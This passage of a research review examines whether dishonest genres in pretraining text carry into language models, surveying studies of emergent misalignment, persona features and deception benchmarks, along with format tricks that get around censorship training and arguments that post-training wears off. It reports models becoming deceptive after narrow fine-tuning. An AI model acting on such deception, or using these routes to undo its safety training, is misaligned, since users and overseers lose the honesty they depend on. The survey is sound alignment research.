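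None of this transfers easily to strategic assertion. The group notes that a single scenario is a tiny share of the training text, but commercial text made up almost a fifth of one unfiltered web sample. Post-training also seems to work best on the behavior it targets. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, all three models whose unfiltered training text included material about well-behaved AIs became *more* misaligned after post-training. They attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic and dangerous requests rather than risks such as deception. Similarly, training a model not to lie may not change its tendency to omit information selectively.

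### When bad data makes correction easier

The idea that bad data can help comes from a study of toxic language by Li, Chen and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering the activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text the models generated after prompts from a standard test.

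| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction then made it less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering raised the loss on ordinary text by the same small amount in both models. Strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the model trained on 4chan and by 0.28 in the clean one, so the last row overstates the 4chan model's advantage. With steering, the benefit of the 4chan posts peaked when they made up about 10% of the training text and shrank beyond that.

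Li and colleagues explain this by how distinctly a model represents a concept. A network has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v has length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others. At 0.8, pushing the activations one unit along the concept's direction also moves them 0.8 units along another concept's direction, so correcting one thing disturbs the other. In a toy network, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern was unusually entangled and became less so as they added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it has no clean direction for a correction to use.

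Their evidence from the larger models is consistent with this but less direct, because they didn't measure entanglement itself in these models. Linear probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average than probes on the clean model. The 4chan-trained model also had more attention heads, the small components that steering adjusts, that specialized in toxicity.

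This result may not extend to marketing, so it isn't enough reason for developers to leave sales pages in the corpus. Li and colleagues mention dishonest text as something developers commonly filter, but they tested only toxicity and leave other traits to future work. Toxicity is also unusually visible, because a model can recognize an insult from the words alone, whereas noticing an omission requires knowing what is missing. Human readers often couldn't agree on whether a web page was selling something, so adding sales pages may not give a model a clean direction for selling, let alone for misleading.

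Their explanation also only partly fits the other experiments. It might account for the model that improved after seeing bad examples throughout training, and OpenAI cites it as a possible reason why bad documents sometimes helped. But Tice and colleagues' models were worse after post-training when they had seen bad examples late in training. Both results would make sense if early exposure builds a clearer concept and late exposure mainly changes behavior. A fairly easy way to check would be to measure how entangled misaligned behavior is in the models Tice and colleagues have released.

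### The missing experiment

All the experiments on self-fulfilling misalignment vary the content about AIs in the corpus. No published experiment appears to vary the amount of marketing, advocacy or fiction in a model's pretraining data and then measure its honesty. Myntti and colleagues varied the register but measured only ability. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes training models on conspiracy web pages and on persuasive arguments, and teaching some of them to prefer the arguments that had shifted readers' opinions most. But it studies how well the models persuade, and a persuasive model could still be honest.

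The missing experiment would need to separate the way sellers write from the facts they write about. An experimenter could use the commercial-bias grades from Idahl and colleagues to find slanted sales pages for mattresses, supplements and a few other products. A language model would rewrite each page as a plain description that includes the drawbacks the seller left out. One model would train on the sales pages and another on the rewrites, with everything else the same. The first corpus would also include separate reviews that mention those drawbacks as often as the rewrites do, so that both models had the same chance to learn them.

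Advocacy needs a different control, because campaign material also pushes an opinion. Including equal amounts from both sides of each issue would help cancel out the effect of those opinions. For fiction, it might be useful to compare stories full of successful liars with otherwise similar stories without them, since adding novels would also change the vocabulary, document length and much else.

The tests should cover topics that the altered text never mentions, such as volcanoes. For instance, someone might ask whether a village on a volcano's slope is a good place to buy a house, when the model can state, if asked directly, that the volcano erupts every few decades. An answer that praises the view and the fertile soil but omits the eruptions would count as misleading even if every sentence were true. Let s be the share of misleading answers under a heading h. The effect of the sales pages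 is then

Δ(h) = s(sales pages, h) − s(plain rewrites, h)

A positive Δ in the encyclopedia would suggest an average, while a positive Δ for the bare question but not in the encyclopedia would suggest a default. The conditional hypothesis predicts no effect on answers about volcanoes.

Two existing methods could add detail to these experiments. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes passing training texts through a base model before any fine-tuning and measuring how far its activations point in a "dishonest" direction. Within a subject area, texts with more wrong answers generally scored higher (median rank correlation 0.80). Across subject areas, the score had almost no relation to how misaligned the trained models became (0.05), so it would be more useful for comparing a sales page with its own rewrite than for ranking a whole corpus. Wen and colleagues' test, which pits what is true against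 what merely sounds true, could show whether sales pages make a model more likely to favor plausible claims over true ones. Their results fluctuated during pretraining, so an experimenter would have to test many checkpoints.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% in misleading answers with reasonable confidence takes about 3,000 questions per model, and ruling out chance differences between training runs takes several runs per corpus. Models the size of Tice and colleagues' would probably know enough to be worth testing, since theirs scored about 53% on MMLU, far more than the models Myntti and colleagues trained. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one complete run at about $35,000, so three runs for each of six corpora (a pair each for marketing, advocacy and fiction) would cost about $630,000.

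Adding the text only at the end of training would take far less compute, but the result could be misleading. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the finished model was better than the unfiltered one when bad examples were spread throughout training, but worse when they were added late. Sellers' pages appear throughout pretraining, so the experiment should spread the added text the same way. It should also leave instruction-formatted data out of midtraining. The base models should be tested first, then all given the same post-training and tested again.

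## Whether dishonesty learned in one area spreads to others

Training on mattress advertising could make a model less candid about volcanoes only if something inside the model affects its honesty on both topics. Nobody has tested this with advertising, but several groups have fine-tuned finished assistants on bad answers in one narrow area and then measured the assistants' behavior in other areas.

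### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes, models trained on secure code didn't change this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever wrote them.

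Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. The largest change was in deception, which rose by 23.1 percentage points, and the model also did 19.5 points worse on TruthfulQA. But of 12 open models, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. The effect usually appeared after a model had almost finished learning the coding task, so stopping training early often prevented it.

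Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. Deception increased more than any other behavior on nine of the datasets. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of its unusual architecture.

### Persona features

The leading explanation is that the model changes its estimate of who is speaking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car repairs also made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, to see which features had become more active. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona", responds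 most strongly in web text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

In the weighted mixture of speakers, fine-tuning in one area could affect others by changing the speakers' weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a malicious character a weight of 1%. This character gives bad health advice 90% of the time, and the ordinary assistant gives it 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad health advice could teach the assistant new errors about health, or it could raise the character's weight to 89%, so that the model gives bad health advice 80% of the time. If the character also recommends crime to half the people who need money, the model will now recommend crime to about 45% of them, even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned money.

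*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports more direct evidence. Fine-tuning in four unrelated areas relied on the same small set of directions in the model's activations, which existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more areas increased the effect, which is slightly worrying because marketing text covers nearly every subject.

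*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct and consistent. If so, a model might become less honest partly because it has lost some of this ability, which the conditional hypothesis requires.

### Small amounts of bad data

Hu, Wang and colleagues tested the effect on honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025). They used three parts of MASK and scored a model as honest when its answer under pressure agreed with its belief or with the truth. They also used DeceptionBench, a set of 180 prompts in which the model reasons in writing before answering. An answer counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts that belief.

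The researchers mixed bad medical answers into about 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 1% share of bad answers lowered the MASK score for providing facts by 25% relative to the original model. The abstract cites the 1% share, but the caption of an introductory figure gives the threshold as 5%. The smallest share they report for DeceptionBench is 2%.

| Share of bad medical answers | Qwen2.5-7B, deception rate | Llama 3.1 8B, deception rate |
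|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | not reported |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | not reported | 30.6% |
| 50% | not reported | 26.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needed about 30% bad data to become clearly more deceptive, and they don't explain why it was more resistant. Their table doesn't show a clear threshold, because Llama's rate fell again at 50%. Llama gave about nine more deceptive answers at 30% than with no bad data, and Qwen gave seven more at 2%, but either increase could be due to chance. When Hu and colleagues mixed the medical answers into a different set of ordinary examples, Qwen's deception rate didn't rise consistently.

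Llama wasn't resistant on MASK either. Its score for providing facts was 62.8 after fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone and 43.1 when 2% of the examples were bad answers. At 1%, Hu and colleagues report an 8% decline from the original model, but their detailed results show a small rise, from 47.8 to 50.4.

Fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone was enough to cut Llama's MASK honesty score on questions about statistics from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% bad answers did not change it further. Separately, training Qwen entirely on subtly wrong medical answers lowered its MASK score for providing facts from 58.8 to 32.1 but raised its score on disinformation from 44.1 to 97.6. These opposite changes suggest that fine-tuning can affect honesty differently across tasks rather than raising or lowering it overall.

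### Wrong answers that did not spread

A negative result from 2026 suggests that training a model to give wrong answers isn't enough to make it dishonest in other areas. Researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of the writers of 400 blog posts, reasoning from evidence in the text and committing to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the transcripts with right answers and another on those with wrong answers. In a second comparison, they trained both copies on the 284 correct transcripts, but for one copy they switched the final answers and left the reasoning unchanged.

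They then tested the models on unrelated material, including questions about topics that the Chinese government censors. Training reduced the share of answers that followed the government's framing by about 14 percentage points, whether the gender labels were true or false. Without the models trained on true labels, this drop would have looked like a change in honesty caused by the false labels. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern, and other training methods also produced no clear difference between true and false labels.

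The researchers also tried to make the answers more like lies by selecting 34 transcripts that argued persuasively for the wrong gender. A linear probe on the model's activations before it began to reason recovered the right gender 74% of the time, so the model often had information that contradicted its answer. Training on these transcripts made the model use the government's framing slightly more but did not affect its MASK score.

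This counts against the idea that any gap between what a model represents and what it says will teach it to be dishonest in general. It is less of a problem for the persona account, because a wrong guess about a blogger's gender doesn't suggest a malicious writer. It is also a fairly weak test of lying. There are only 34 examples, and random guessing would be right half the time, so even a probe that is right 74% of the time suggests something closer to a hunch than a firm belief.

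### When the model is sure the answer is false

*Knowingly Wrong* reports the opposite result for answers that a model firmly disbelieves. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the most extreme. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

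Strong disbelief could explain the difference from the gender experiment, since a model predicts where the Eiffel Tower is with more confidence than who wrote a blog post. But absurd answers also suggest that the speaker is joking or trolling. Wang and colleagues found that features for sarcasm became more active after training on obviously bad advice. Disbelief alone also doesn't fit their results, because subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice.

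A second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* held the false fact constant. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose outcomes the model knew and generated two sets of training answers for each. One set came from a model told to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. The other came from a model that had read a detailed description of a world where that outcome was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the first set, those that still represented the true outcome more strongly tended to be more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96).

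This is better evidence that contradicting a belief matters, but it isn't conclusive, because the two sets also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to tell them apart. Neither safety filters nor measurements of persona features could predict which set would do more harm.

### One control or several

Some results suggest that different kinds of dishonesty have separate controls. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding problems, it became more deceptive but gave no misaligned answers on their main test. A feature that responds to one character lying to another strongly increased deception about software tools, but the toxic persona feature didn't.

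Domingues and colleagues found a similar separation in behavior. They measured each change as a share of the room left for a behavior to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, gives a Δ of about 0.43. That was the average for deception in Gemma 4 31B, whose Δ for sycophancy was only 0.01. Across all the models, the usual overall misalignment score explained 79% of the variation in hostility toward humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. The customer service agents in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also lied more in some areas than others, and the areas differed from model to model.

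Evidence from models' internal representations is mixed. Ying and colleagues found that although probes for truth failed on sycophantic lies, a probe trained on all their types of truth and lying did well on every type, so a general signal exists. But steering a model along this signal slightly worsened its answers, while steering along the signal for a specific type made the model more confident in correct answers. A model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation to produce its answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) adds that these signals change with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

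The separation may be weaker in base models. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), Ying and colleagues' probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Dishonesty may therefore spread somewhat more easily during pretraining, though 0.74 is still far below the score expected from a single shared signal.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built lie detectors from the difference between a model's activations when it plays a dishonest character and when it plays an honest one. On three of four models, their main version worked better than ordinary probes across different kinds of lies. But a version based on characters who deny what they know flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether or not it was true. They needed a separate signal for whether the model knew the answer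 to tell lies from honest denials, and this worked clearly on only two models.

Several partly shared mechanisms explain these results better than a single one does. A persona can change many behaviors at once, but flattery, cheating and false denials seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. Training on text from one dishonest genre could therefore affect some kinds of dishonesty in other areas without affecting the rest.

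### Which training data resembles marketing

The clearest evidence that dishonesty spreads comes from training models on harmful advice. Some selling resembles such advice, for example pushing a risky investment on someone who can't afford the loss. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on subtly bad financial advice, it scored 21 on MASK for providing facts, compared with 49 after training on good financial advice. Training on subtly wrong mathematics had a much smaller effect.

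Most marketing is milder than this. A mattress page, for example, makes plausible claims and does little harm. The false gender labels were also plausible and harmless, and some came with persuasive arguments, but nobody stood to gain from them. Campaign material usually fits its claims into a coherent story, much like the more elaborate stories in *Knowingly Wrong*. Plausible misconceptions in a coherent story are probably the closest match to ordinary marketing and advocacy, and they caused less misalignment than bare assertions of the same falsehoods.

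Untruthfulness can still spread more narrowly, from some misconceptions to others. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Alpaca on untruthful answers made it less truthful about unrelated misconceptions. However, none of these datasets contains true statements chosen to mislead, the kind a careful copywriter uses.

### Why fine-tuning says little about pretraining

Web pages don't seem to have the same effect as examples written for fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. They found descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of coercion, and many political blogs and opinion posts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most influential feature was labeled "Propagandistic Praise", and amplifying it made about 25%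 of the model's answers misaligned. So at least one assistant has an internal link between a persuasive style and broader misbehavior.

Yet fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and it often made the models incoherent. When Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with much less incoherence. They don't know whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing caused the change. Wang and colleagues also found almost no misalignment after training GPT-4o on human-written flawed code and incorrect mathematics, once they excluded incoherent models.

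Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. The assistant gives every bad answer in a fine-tuning set, so those answers are good evidence of what the assistant is like. On the web, misleading claims on a mattress company's page come from that company, so they don't provide similar evidence about other writers.

Bad examples are also far more concentrated in fine-tuning data than in pretraining data. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tried, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, although the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. Finished assistants also start out better aligned than base models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. The two base models they tested each showed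 a significant effect in only one of two training runs.

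## Whether post-training replaces or covers earlier dispositions

If fine-tuning on bad advice can make a model play the assistant as a villain learned from web text, ordinary post-training may similarly make it play the assistant as a more candid character. The supplement seller character would then remain in the model at a lower weight, and might reappear in situations that post-training didn't cover. Or post-training may change the model so thoroughly that the seller's habits stay out of its plain answers, however someone asks the question.

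### Three tests

Suppose that a base model slants 20% of its answers to bare questions about vitamins and mattresses, and that the assistant made from it slants 2%. An experimenter would want three results before concluding that post-training replaced the old disposition. The rate should stay near 2% when the question comes in another format, such as plain text without the markers that divide a chat into turns. It should also stay there after further training on harmless material unrelated to candor. Finally, whatever produced the slanting inside the network should have changed. If post-training changed only the default behavior, so that the rate climbs back toward 20% in another format or after more training, then it covered the disposition.

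If we treat the model as a mixture of speakers, P(seller | x) is the probability that it writes as a seller in context x. Covering lowers this probability only when x is a chat, while replacement lowers it in every context that doesn't call for a seller. Neither has to change P(y | seller, x), the probability that the model writes text y when it is writing as a seller, so a gushing advertisement written on request doesn't show that an earlier disposition has returned. A fair format test therefore has to change the format without hinting at a different speaker, which is difficult.

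The conditional hypothesis more or less predicts that post-training covers earlier dispositions rather than replacing them. If a base model has no settled default, only a blend of speakers, post-training can simply add a speaker tied to the chat format. On the default hypothesis, the base model already has a default, which post-training may or may not remove.

Results may also be mixed. The rate could stay at 2% in plain English text and rise to 15% in Filipino, or post-training could replace outright lying but only cover the habit of leaving things out. A rise after further training is a relapse only if it moves toward the base model's rate. If it went well past that rate, to 40% for example, the model would have learned something new. The tests therefore need the base model for comparison, and some of the studies that come closest to running them didn't include it.

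### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples and got a strong assistant, which they named LIMA. They proposed that post-training changes little, an idea they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In their view, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

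*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes other evidence that has been offered for the hypothesis. Developers can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as it has, and a carefully written prompt can make a base model follow instructions with no further training. Critics replied that if the abilities were already there, a model's scores should level off after very little post-training, but on many tasks they keep rising for a long time.

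Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace the dispute to vague terms and offer a definition. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, for someone who already has a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance using the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any examples, extra parameters or prompts it relies on. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. For three open models and three tasks (school mathematics, translation and following instructions), programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance in some cases. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training made the abilities available from pretraining easy to use, so that far shorter programs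 reached the same level.

None of these tasks involves honesty. A short program also doesn't show whether post-training replaces or covers earlier dispositions, because its length measures how much information it takes to change a behavior, not how widely the change applies. In principle, one small edit could make a model candid in every format and language.

The measure is more useful in reverse, where an experimenter looks for the shortest program that makes a finished assistant slant its answers as often as its base model did. If removing the chat markers were enough, post-training would only have covered the disposition, but if the program needed megabytes of sales pages, post-training would have come close to replacing it. The program couldn't include a request for spin, because any capable model can write spin on request.

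### What changes inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions from the inside. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and used simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." For each model they computed a truth direction, the difference between its average activations on true and on false statements:

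t = mean h(true statements) − mean h(false statements)

where h is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. This direction can serve as a linear probe for whether a new statement is true.

Post-training hardly changed the direction in Llama's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A probe built from the base model classified statements using the post-trained model's activations about as well as the post-trained model's own probe did, with differences of less than four percentage points on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

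The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction the same way, by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. They then removed it while the post-trained Llama responded to 100 harmful requests, and added it for 100 harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
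|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The model's own | 1% | 100% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, although the base model itself refused 21% of the harmful requests. In another version of Llama, fine-tuned only on example conversations, adding the base model's direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. So some kinds of post-training leave more of the old mechanism working than others.

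A model needs to distinguish true from false both to be candid and to mislead, as Frankfurt's liar does. The stable truth direction would probably survive post-training in either case, so it is limited evidence about whether earlier dispositions survive. Refusal is better evidence because it is a behavior rather than a representation of the world. The contrast suggests that post-training can give a behavior a largely new basis when it targets that behavior directly. To test this for inherited spin, researchers could find a direction in the base model that separates shaded answers from candid ones about the same facts, then check whether it still has any effect on the assistant.

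Du and colleagues also traced where the models store facts by copying internal states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking which copies changed the answer. The locations were nearly identical before and after post-training. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. This is a mixed case, since post-training apparently added new ways of representing facts and left the old ones usable.

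To state a fact it represents, a model has to use that representation to produce an answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) finds that post-training makes most of its difference at this step. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions two kinds of question with known answers: whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and whether a statement was true, including statements containing "not".

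Linear probes could separate human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers could not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by a further 0.34 on average. d′ measures how far apart a judge's evidence for two classes lies, in standard deviations, regardless of any bias toward one answer. On negated statements, post-training improved the answers instead. Several base models answered badly even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, and post-training corrected their answers.

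Laubrock then swapped parts between checkpoints to locate the change. In the authorship experiments, the two models with a saved checkpoint for every stage changed during supervised fine-tuning, and the parameters responsible were in the early layers. From about the middle of the network onward, though, the model's internal state at the question after the text carried the change, not its state at the text itself. The models represented the text in much the same way but used it differently. Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as representations go. But the change starts in the early layers, so it is more than a surface change to the output.

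A small amount of training could determine whether the model's answers improved or became inverted. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. Training a model to be candid on one kind of question may therefore not make it candid on others. Laubrock also tested judgments of whether hotel reviews are genuine, the task closest to commercial honesty, but the results were less conclusive.

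A test of internal change should therefore look at how the model turns its representations into output. Both studies suggest that post-training alters this process and leaves the representations mostly in place. Neither shows whether the old process still works when the model is used outside its chat format.

### Asking in another format

Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so those models are a natural case for the format test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects. The models usually refused, deflected or stated falsehoods, but they occasionally gave the facts, so they had the knowledge. The researchers compiled more than 1,500 facts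 from an uncensored model's answers and used another model to count how many each response stated or contradicted.

Three methods worked best, though no method removed every falsehood. One dropped the chat markers and had the model continue plain text. Another put 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions into the prompt. The third fine-tuned the model on examples of general honesty unrelated to China. In the smaller model, ten ordinary answers to each question together revealed 26% of the facts, compared with 73% after honesty training. The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, all of which had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty.

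By the format test, post-training had largely covered what these models knew rather than replacing it. The covered knowledge was truthful, and the dishonesty came from post-training. The worry about web text is the reverse, that post-training lays an honest default over inherited spin. The study shows that post-training can hide something without removing it, but spin might behave differently from facts. A fact is either in the model or not, and Casademunt and colleagues could be sure the facts were there because none of their methods supplied them. When a change of format produces spin, an experimenter has to rule out that the model produced it only because the new format called for it.

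The plain-text method has this problem because it changes the format and the speaker at once. Its text described a conversation with a censored Chinese AI, gave an evasive answer, explained that a more objective AI would respond differently, and stopped just as an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Casademunt and colleagues attribute part of the method's success to the change of persona. When they kept the chat markers but had the model write the user's next message, the larger model usually went on to answer the question itself. Its answer was almost always still censored, so changing the format alone isn't always enough to avoid censorship.

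Filling the prompt with answers to random, unrelated requests also made the models notably more honest, and the method became less effective beyond 16 examples, so the 16 correct answers may not have worked by setting an honest example either. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that censorship training weakens over a long conversation, perhaps because it mostly used short ones. If so, the relevant difference is how much text comes before the question, and a test for inherited spin should vary that too.

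Casademunt and colleagues' choice of questions also favors shallow censorship, because they preferred questions that sometimes drew lies and sometimes the truth over ones that the models always refused. They tested only finished models, so the study can't show how much of the censorship post-training added and how much was already in the Chinese web text that the models learned from. The base model may matter, because a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 stated far fewer falsehoods than R1 did. Casademunt and colleagues think this may be because the underlying Llama was uncensored, which would mean that something from before the imitation training had survived it.

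They also found that the censored models could identify their own false answers. When the researchers attributed an answer to another model and asked the censored model to judge it, the censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. This fits the evidence from Laubrock and from Du and colleagues that post-training changes what a model outputs about a fact far more readily than whether the model represents it.

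### Whether models spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a post-trained model has a built-in tendency, called elasticity, to return to its pretrained behavior. Its theoretical argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model of limited size has to share its capacity among everything it compresses.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller post-training data, and D₃ an even smaller set of new data. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that as D₃ grows the model compresses both older sets less well, at rates related by

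dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the two older sets, relative to what is possible, and l is the size of D₃ as a fraction of D₂. The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and post-training used 1 billion, k is 10,000, and a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the post-training data roughly 10,000 times faster than its fit to the web text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

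The proof assumes that the model compresses all three sets together, each weighted by its size. But developers train on them one after another, and recent data can affect the model far more than its size suggests, as it did in the ships experiment. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular kind of statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. Even if the theorem held for real models, it would show only that they lose the effects of post-training quickly, after which they might behave like the new data rather than like the web.

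To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal portions and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints to imitate the answers of earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On TruthfulQA, one of the datasets, the loss for Llama 2 7B was 0.20 going backward from the third checkpoint to the first and 0.25 going forward.

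Ji and colleagues conclude that training a model back toward an earlier checkpoint is easier than training it forward to a later one. But the later checkpoint has also had more training on text in the same style as the answers, so it may start with a lower loss on any such answers, including those of the earlier checkpoint. Some of the differences in loss are also tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721 in one TruthfulQA comparison.

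The second part tested rebound by fine-tuning two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in versions of one small model with more pretraining.

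This experiment tests opposite training rather than harmless training, so a model that writes hostile film reviews after fine-tuning on them may be returning to an earlier state or just learning what it is shown. A decline that slows down could mean that the model is near its pretrained behavior, as Ji and colleagues believe, or near its new target. The finding that more positive training led to a worse result is harder to explain away. The extra examples may have given the model a clearer representation of the contrast between positive and negative, which could then have made the negative training more effective. This would resemble the finding that models trained on 4chan posts were easier to make polite.

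Evidence from harmless training is thin and mixed. Ji and colleagues cite earlier reports that fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken a model's safety training. Du and colleagues' results indicate that refusal has a largely new basis inside the post-trained model, yet it seems fairly easy to disable. Evidently, a disposition can pass the internal test and still fail the reversion test, because a new mechanism can sit beside an old one that takes over again when the new one fails.

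Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning their censored models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made them more truthful about censored subjects. The censorship training might have been wearing off. But when they kept the same instructions and used answers written by a DeepSeek model, the censored models became less honest. None of those examples was meant to teach anything about censorship, so data that looks harmless may still pass on something from the model that wrote it. To check for reversion, an experimenter should probably use several sources of harmless data and see whether they all change honesty in the same direction.

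In the largest test of harmless training, Tice and colleagues' models generally kept their level of misalignment, which counts against a strong form of elasticity. But Hu and colleagues found that a Llama assistant became much less honest on one part of MASK after ordinary fine-tuning. Without the base model's score on the same questions, we can't tell whether the assistant reverted to an earlier disposition or just got worse at the task.

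### When training removes the mention and not the act

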